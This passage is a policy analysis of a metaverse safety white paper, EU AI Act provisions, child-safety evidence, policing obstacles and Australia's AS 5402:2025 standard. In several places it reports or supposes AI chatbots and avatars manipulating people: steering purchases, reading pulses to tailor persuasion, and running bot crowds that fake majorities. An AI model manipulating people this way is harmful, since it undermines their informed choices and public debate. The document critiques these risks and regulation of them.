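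Researchers have shown that headset movements can identify people and that chatbots can steer opinions and purchases, often without people noticing. Only one small experiment suggests that bodily signals add to this. Three capabilities remain forecasts: accurate emotion reading, long-term profiles that predict how someone will respond to a sales pitch, and avatars that pass for people through a whole conversation in a virtual world. Wallace and Rosenberg cite a 2022 study in which people couldn't tell AI-made faces from real ones, but a face is much easier to fake than a person in conversation.

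### Where the rules get difficult

The limit of natural human ability is hard to use as a legal test. An experienced poker player notices things that most people miss, and software that recognises only obvious smiles can still watch a million faces at once. Standards Australia avoided the problem in its summary by describing a right not to have emotional reactions "assessed and stored" at all, which is broader than the white paper's rule. A list of forbidden signals, such as heart rate and pupil size, would be easier to enforce than either, but it would need exceptions. The Alliance's 2022 recommendations had one for approved health and wellness uses. The white paper's rule on vital signs doesn't, so it could stop a stress-management app from working.

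A bigger problem with the ban on persuasion loops is that they also occur in ordinary conversation, as Wallace and Rosenberg partly admit when they write that "we humans usually just call it — a conversation". Any chatbot that answers an objection has sensed a reaction and adjusted to it, so the ban, taken literally, would cover a program that persuades smokers to quit.

A narrower rule could apply only when a sponsor pays for the persuasion and the system uses signals that the person did not deliberately send. This would cover the couple in the coffeehouse and exempt the stop-smoking program. It would also exempt the bookselling chatbot, which needed only text, so it would miss the kind of commercial manipulation best supported by evidence. Rosenberg seems less worried about selling than he was. In 2026 he wrote that using AI to "optimally upsell customers is not a societal threat", and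 that the danger lies in using the same tactics for propaganda.

The right to behavioural privacy conflicts with other parts of the white paper. Wallace and Rosenberg want platforms to delete behavioural data, but they also want robust moderation and ways for users to report abuse, both of which need evidence. The short recordings that Horizon Worlds saves when a user makes a report are a decent compromise for a sudden assault, but they wouldn't help much with an adult who befriends a child over several weeks.

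Enforcing the rights would also require records, because an investigator can't tell from the outside whether an avatar changed the subject after reading someone's pulse. Wei and colleagues recommend that systems log which bodily signals were available, when the AI received them and what instructions it had. The log need not contain the heart rates themselves, so a platform could delete the sensitive data and still show an auditor how it had used that data. Adding this requirement would strengthen the white paper, and a standards body could write the technical specification.

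### European law and the problem of crowds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban, which took effect in February 2025, applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions virtual reality as a technology that could make such manipulation easier, but adds that lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves.

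The white paper proposes banning a method, whereas the EU's test depends largely on the result. The coffeehouse couple are clearly deceptive, but a man who ends up with a slightly more expensive car has probably not suffered significant harm. The case would be stronger if they pushed him into a loan he couldn't repay. The EU's approach leaves ordinary conversation alone, but it requires regulators to show each time that harm occurred or was likely.

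The Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban them in shops or virtual worlds, but classes them as high-risk there, which brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. Whoever uses such a system must also inform the people exposed to it. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The Act also requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The white paper's authenticity rule is aimed instead at hidden sponsorship, since a person can know that an avatar is a machine without knowing that a car company is paying for it.

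Neither set of rules deals fully with a danger that Vică, Voinea and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*. Avatarobots are digital agents that speak, behave and sometimes look like people, and run partly or wholly without continuous human control. In large numbers they could create "synthetic majorities", making an unpopular opinion look popular. For example, a hundred avatars cheering for a candidate could mislead a voter who never speaks to any of them. The effect doesn't depend on reading anyone's emotions or storing a profile.

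Vică and colleagues propose three criteria for judging political speech in virtual worlds: authenticity (someone is responsible for it), non-domination (economic power does not control it) and verifiability (people can check where it came from). Of the white paper's four rights, only experiential authenticity comes close to these criteria, because Wallace and Rosenberg count political messages and state actors as promotion. But a government that secretly runs a crowd of avatars will not label them, so the platform would have to find out who is behind each one. That might mean verifying users' identities, which would give platforms more of the personal data that Wallace and Rosenberg want to keep from them.

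## Harassment, child safety and crime: the 2023 papers and the 2025 standard

People were already harassing one another in virtual worlds when Wallace founded the Alliance, so this part of her case depends less on forecasts than the warnings about AI-run salesmen do. But the best-known figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

### What the numbers counted

Wallace and Rosenberg write that on VRChat "a user-on-user violation occurs about once every seven minutes". Their source is a December 2021 study, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, summarised in *New research shows Metaverse is not safe for kids*. Researchers recorded 11.5 hours of activity on VRChat and found 100 potential violations of Facebook's policies for virtual reality, or one every 6.9 minutes. The incidents included sexual harassment, threats of violence and users coaxing minors into repeating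 racist slurs.

Wallace and Rosenberg drop the word "potential". They also cite the study twice close together, the second time as "a recent study conducted in VR Chat", so a reader could easily mistake it for two studies. The rate measures how often a researcher came across something objectionable, not how often a typical user becomes a victim. Someone who visits crowded public rooms will see more abuse than a child who plays with friends.

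Meta had responded to harassment in its own apps with a "personal boundary" that keeps avatars about four feet apart. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Mark Zuckerberg has sacrificed safety in his pursuit of a mass-market metaverse* points out that the vast majority of the 100 incidents involved no virtual contact, so a boundary would have done little about them.

The study's most useful result is probably that only 51 of the 100 incidents met Facebook's criteria for a report, and the researchers received no response to any of the 51. The company rejected reports that it couldn't match to a username. *Horizon Worlds Exposed*, a later study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, drew on 100 visits by researchers to Meta's own virtual world and found that minors were routinely exposed to adult content and harassment. That extends the finding to a second platform, though the same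 campaign group did both studies.

Another figure, that one in five users has felt unsafe, comes from the eSafety Commissioner's *Read the fine print before sending your child to Mars these holidays*. It covers surveyed young people who had used immersive or "metaverse" environments, not Australians in general. Feeling unsafe could also mean anything from being frightened by a game to being asked for photographs by an adult.

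Few Australian adults could have answered such a question. The eSafety Commissioner's *The metaverse* reports on a survey of more than 5,000 adults in late 2022, of whom only 4%, or about 200 people, had used the metaverse in the previous year. The platform they named most often was Minecraft, which most people play on an ordinary screen. Some 61% said they had used haptic technology, which seems plausible only if they counted vibrating game controllers.

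### Children in headsets and on Roblox

More recent evidence is stronger on how platforms fail than on how many children they harm. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children in virtual reality. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers in VR had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the recording deleted. Meta rejected the allegations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022.

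In 2025, the British research firm Revealing Reality tested Roblox's safeguards with accounts registered to fictional people of different ages. Its adult account could ask its five-year-old's account for Snapchat details in thinly coded language. Both accounts belonged to the researchers, so the test shows that an adult could do this but does not measure how often adults try. eSafety later found similar weaknesses in its own tests of Roblox.

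Roblox has since required users to pass a facial age check before they can chat. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, cites error rates for this kind of software in its *Comments to Standards Australia Regarding Children's Safety in the Metaverse* (2025). The age-estimation company Yoti reported that its software was wrong by an average of 1.3 years for children aged 6 to 12 and 1.4 years for teenagers. That is accurate enough to keep a six-year-old out of a room for teenagers, but not to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

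Sharing a headset creates a problem that phones mostly don't have. ITIF compares headsets to the old family computer because a household owns one, an adult sets it up and everybody uses the adult's account. Every app therefore treats a child wearing the headset as an adult, and the child may even be able to switch off the parental controls. Iris recognition, which Apple's Vision Pro headset uses, would distinguish the child from the adult, but it would also give the device another piece of biometric data.

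### The Darkverse claim

Wallace went well beyond this evidence when the white paper came out on 12 May 2023. In a statement published by Standards Australia, she said that avatars run by generative AI in the "Darkverse" "have been used to groom and blackmail children". She gave this as a reason for immediate regulation.

The statement names no case, police force or study. The security company Trend Micro had used the word "Darkverse" in an August 2022 report for a hidden part of the metaverse, similar to the dark web, that it expected criminals to use. The white paper cites no case either. Wallace and Rosenberg warn that criminals will use avatars with altered ages to target children, but their evidence of existing abuse is the VRChat study, which recorded ordinary users.

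Less than four weeks later, the Alliance held an online meeting on policing, where the speakers included Wallace and representatives of INTERPOL and the Australian Federal Police. The Alliance's paper on the meeting leaves out crimes in the Darkverse because they "require further research". It lists manipulation by generative AI through avatars among the crimes that participants expected but had not yet seen. Police don't always disclose what they are investigating, and the list came from a discussion, not a search of case files. Even so, the participants were the people most likely to have heard of such a case.

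Perhaps she combined two real problems. Adults do hide behind avatars to approach children. Separately, the FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were using AI to turn ordinary photographs, including those of minors, into sexual images and blackmailing the victims by threatening to publish them. Criminals can do this without a virtual world, so a metaverse law would probably not have covered it.

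### Where a virtual crime happens

The June paper is more careful than Wallace's statement. It was also meant to feed into the work of INTERPOL's metaverse expert group, which was then drafting the first classification of metaverse crimes. The classification had ten broad categories, including financial crime, terrorism and crimes against children. INTERPOL published its own white paper on policing the metaverse in January 2024.

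The Responsible Metaverse Alliance lists five obstacles for police:

1. National laws don't fit virtual worlds. Definitions of harassment, for example, should cover touching and the use of symbols.
2. Countries lack the agreements they need to share evidence and decide who investigates.
3. Officers don't know the technology as well as the criminals do.
4. Companies don't design their products for safety and human rights from the start.
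5. Users often don't know the risks, how to report a crime or even that they are victims of one.

On the second obstacle, the Alliance argues that immersive technology upends the idea of "place", so existing rules on jurisdiction practically don't apply. This seems overstated. A child wearing a headset in Brisbane is still in Brisbane, the offender also has a physical location, and police were dealing with crimes that spanned several countries long before VR. The Alliance expected the problem to grow as virtual worlds merged and it became unclear which platform someone was on, but the large platforms have mostly stayed separate.

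Getting evidence from a foreign company is a more serious difficulty, but governments had already begun to address it. Australia and the United States signed an agreement in 2021 that lets Australian authorities request data on serious crimes directly from American companies. It took effect in January 2024.

The Alliance's argument about definitions is stronger. In January 2024, British newspapers reported that police were investigating an attack by several men's avatars on the avatar of a girl under 16. Investigators might find all the men and still struggle to charge them with sexual assault, because the offence in England requires physical touching. A law against the conduct itself would help more in such a case than a new theory of where the conduct happened.

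The Alliance also wants regulators to hold platforms responsible when their design makes crimes easier, even if the company didn't intend it. It attributes platforms' impunity partly to Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for much of what their users post. Yet it acknowledges that police need these companies' help to investigate. These aims are compatible if the law requires companies to cooperate, but they may conflict if handing over evidence of a crime also exposes a company's own negligence.

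### From prosecution to disruption

By October 2023, when the Responsible Metaverse Alliance held its second policing meeting, the discussion had moved from catching offenders to disruption, meaning tactics that stop criminals from operating whether or not anyone is convicted. The Alliance wants police to give disruption priority because prosecution is slow and other people become victims while a case goes through the courts.

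Deleting criminals' accounts doesn't work for long, because they open new ones. Police can take over the accounts instead. Dutch police took over and ran Hansa, a drug market on the dark web. Australian police ran a child abuse forum to identify its users. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police got criminals to use an encrypted messaging service that the police secretly controlled. Other tactics include working with the companies that host criminals' websites, removing malicious software from infected computers and using AI to detect unusual activity.

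None of these operations took place in a virtual world, and the Alliance admits that police have no established tactics for one. It makes two modest recommendations, to train officers by having them spend time in virtual worlds and to set up a group in which police, technologists and others can design tactics together. Participants believed the metaverse had mostly given existing criminals new opportunities, so the older operations may well be a reasonable guide.

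Policing virtual worlds while protecting privacy is difficult. The Alliance calls end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the platform from reading messages, "critically important for user safety". It also says encryption is why police need to be present in virtual worlds, where they can see and hear what they can't intercept. It wants to balance effective policing with human rights but doesn't say how. For example, it leaves open whether an undercover officer could sit in on a private gathering where only one person is a suspect.

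The Alliance says the legal threshold for a warrant to take over an account needs clarifying. Australia's parliament had set one two years earlier, in a 2021 law that lets a magistrate authorise federal police to take control of an account when they are investigating a serious offence. AI monitoring of a whole platform raises a bigger question, because it would cover everyone there, without a suspect or a warrant. The Alliance discusses such monitoring in a short paragraph and asks for more study of the ethics.

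One of the four aims of the policing series was to work out what regulation people need, but the planned third paper never appeared and the first two do little more than list gaps. The wider field has not settled the question either. Neroni Rezende, Hine and colleagues (2026) write in *Policing Across and Within Metaverses* that explicit abuse is increasing and that regulators are still considering whether to police these spaces at all.

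### What the Alliance asked of teachers

Two weeks after the policing meeting would have been a natural pause, but the Alliance was already working on schools. The Responsible Metaverse Alliance's *Educators in the Metaverse* (2023) came out of an October 2023 meeting with teachers and experts from four continents. It sorts the risks to young people into four classes:

- **Physical and psychological harm** covers bullying, grooming, overuse, headaches and collisions with classroom furniture.
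- **Information and privacy risks** include data breaches, identity theft and advertising aimed at a child's emotional state.
- **Societal harm** means misinformation and growing used to extreme ideas.
- **Financial, legal and regulatory risks** range from scams to copyright disputes.

The most persuasive examples came from the teachers, some of whom had seen strangers burst into their virtual classrooms. Another participant said students had become anxious when they saw a hummingbird up close, which no content rating would have flagged.

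The evidence for the benefits is weaker. The Responsible Metaverse Alliance cites one study as evidence of improvements in how kindergarten children learn the English alphabet, but the title in its reference list is about teaching mathematics in primary schools. It also cites a finding that students in immersive VR finished a task more than twice as fast as those using traditional computer programs, but finishing one task faster doesn't show that they learned more.

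Its main complaint is that teachers have to vet content, research harms and judge products whose makers disclose little, when these duties belong to companies and regulators. One participant described picking a provider as "choosing your poison". The Alliance wants governments to make Safety by Design compulsory, base it on the best interests of the child and pay for independent research.

In the meantime, it gives teachers a checklist of 24 points in five groups: whether the technology is appropriate, whether teacher and students are ready, physical and psychological safety, privacy, and content. Many are sensible, such as clearing away tables and making sure students know how to leave the virtual world. Others are unrealistic, such as identifying all of the students' relevant conditions, including epilepsy, depression and post-traumatic stress, some of which a student may have good reasons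 not to disclose. The checklist therefore adds to the burden that the Alliance objects to, though teachers already using headsets can't wait for a law.

The most effective check is probably to keep headsets off the internet, which would block strangers, advertising and unsuitable downloads. Students would also lose the shared world and have a VR lesson instead of a metaverse, but that may be enough for learning anatomy.

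### From the white paper to AS 5402:2025

Standards Australia published *Children's Safety in the Metaverse* (AS 5402:2025) on 27 June 2025, after releasing a draft for public comment in December 2024. The 72-page standard is a "practical framework for advancing children's safety in the metaverse". It focuses on children, although the white paper had put manipulation first and suggested children only as a possible extra focus.

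The standard's contents follow the child-safety section of the white paper quite closely. Five of the seven kinds of measure that Wallace and Rosenberg suggested have an obvious counterpart among its headings.

| Measure in the white paper | Closest heading in AS 5402:2025 |
|---|---|
| Age verification | Age assurance |
| Content moderation | Building effective moderation systems |
| User reporting | No separate heading |
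| Parental controls | Supervision and control mechanisms |
| Education and awareness | Educational initiatives for children |
| Data protection | Online privacy and data protection |
| Access control, such as two-factor authentication | No separate heading |

The standard also has sections on grooming, harassment through avatars and "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A section on giving data to investigators addresses one of the obstacles described in the policing papers. The chapters on specific risks have separate recommendations for industry, government and parents, so the standard at least divides the work that, according to the schools paper, had fallen heavily on teachers.

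The 2025 standard gives much less space to manipulation. Advertising, emotional profiling and AI-run spokespeople don't appear in its headings, although the sections on dark patterns and headset data could naturally cover them. The ban on immersive advertising to children that the Responsible Metaverse Alliance proposed in 2022 would have fitted a children's standard well. The choice of subject was still reasonable, because there is better evidence that adults approach children in virtual worlds than that avatars can sell products by monitoring users' pulses.

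Standards Australia's *Virtual fight for kids' safety* (2024) used a survey of 1,000 parents and 300 teachers to show the need for a standard. In the survey, 83% of parents and 70% of teachers didn't know, or weren't sure, what the metaverse was. Yet 94% of parents wanted standards to make it safer, and 75% of teachers said their pupils used it for education. If these figures cover everyone in the survey, at least 45% of the teachers said their pupils used the metaverse but weren't sure what it was themselves. The survey is good evidence of confusion and of general worry about children online, but it doesn't reliably show how many schools use virtual worlds.

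The same announcement says that two-thirds of metaverse users are under 16. A survey of parents and teachers couldn't establish that, and an executive at Standards Australia had already used the figure in May 2023. ITIF then repeated the figure as a finding of Standards Australia's research.

In its comments on the draft, ITIF prefers an optional "child flag" that parents switch on in a device's operating system, so that apps treat everyone else as an adult. ITIF would turn on the most important protections by default, such as limits on who can message a child, but leave screen time and personalised recommendations to parents. The eSafety Commissioner's *How virtual 3D spaces can intensify harm* puts more weight on defaults than ITIF does, because abuse in immersive spaces is hard to capture and moderators often arrive too late. The survey supports eSafety's view. Only 44% of parents knew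 of the risks, and 30% did not know whom their children were interacting with, so many would probably never switch on a flag.

Inman Grant welcomed the final standard as a chance to "proactively implement safeguards", according to Standards Australia (2025). The standard is voluntary, and the launch statement describes protections that companies "should consider seriously".

It is unclear whether the Alliance helped to write the standard. The Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Landmark Standard to Empower and Protect Children in the Metaverse* names the drafting committee as MV-002 and says that the federation supported a representative on it. MV-002 is probably the expert committee that Standards Australia promised in response to the white paper, so Wallace may deserve some credit for the committee. But the announcements of the draft and the final standard mention neither her nor the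 Alliance.

There is no clear sign that companies have adopted the standard. Standards Australia named no company at the launch that had agreed to follow it, and Roblox made its child-safety commitments to eSafety instead. The standard may be most likely to have an effect indirectly, if eSafety or a court uses it to judge what a careful company would have done under the new duty of care.
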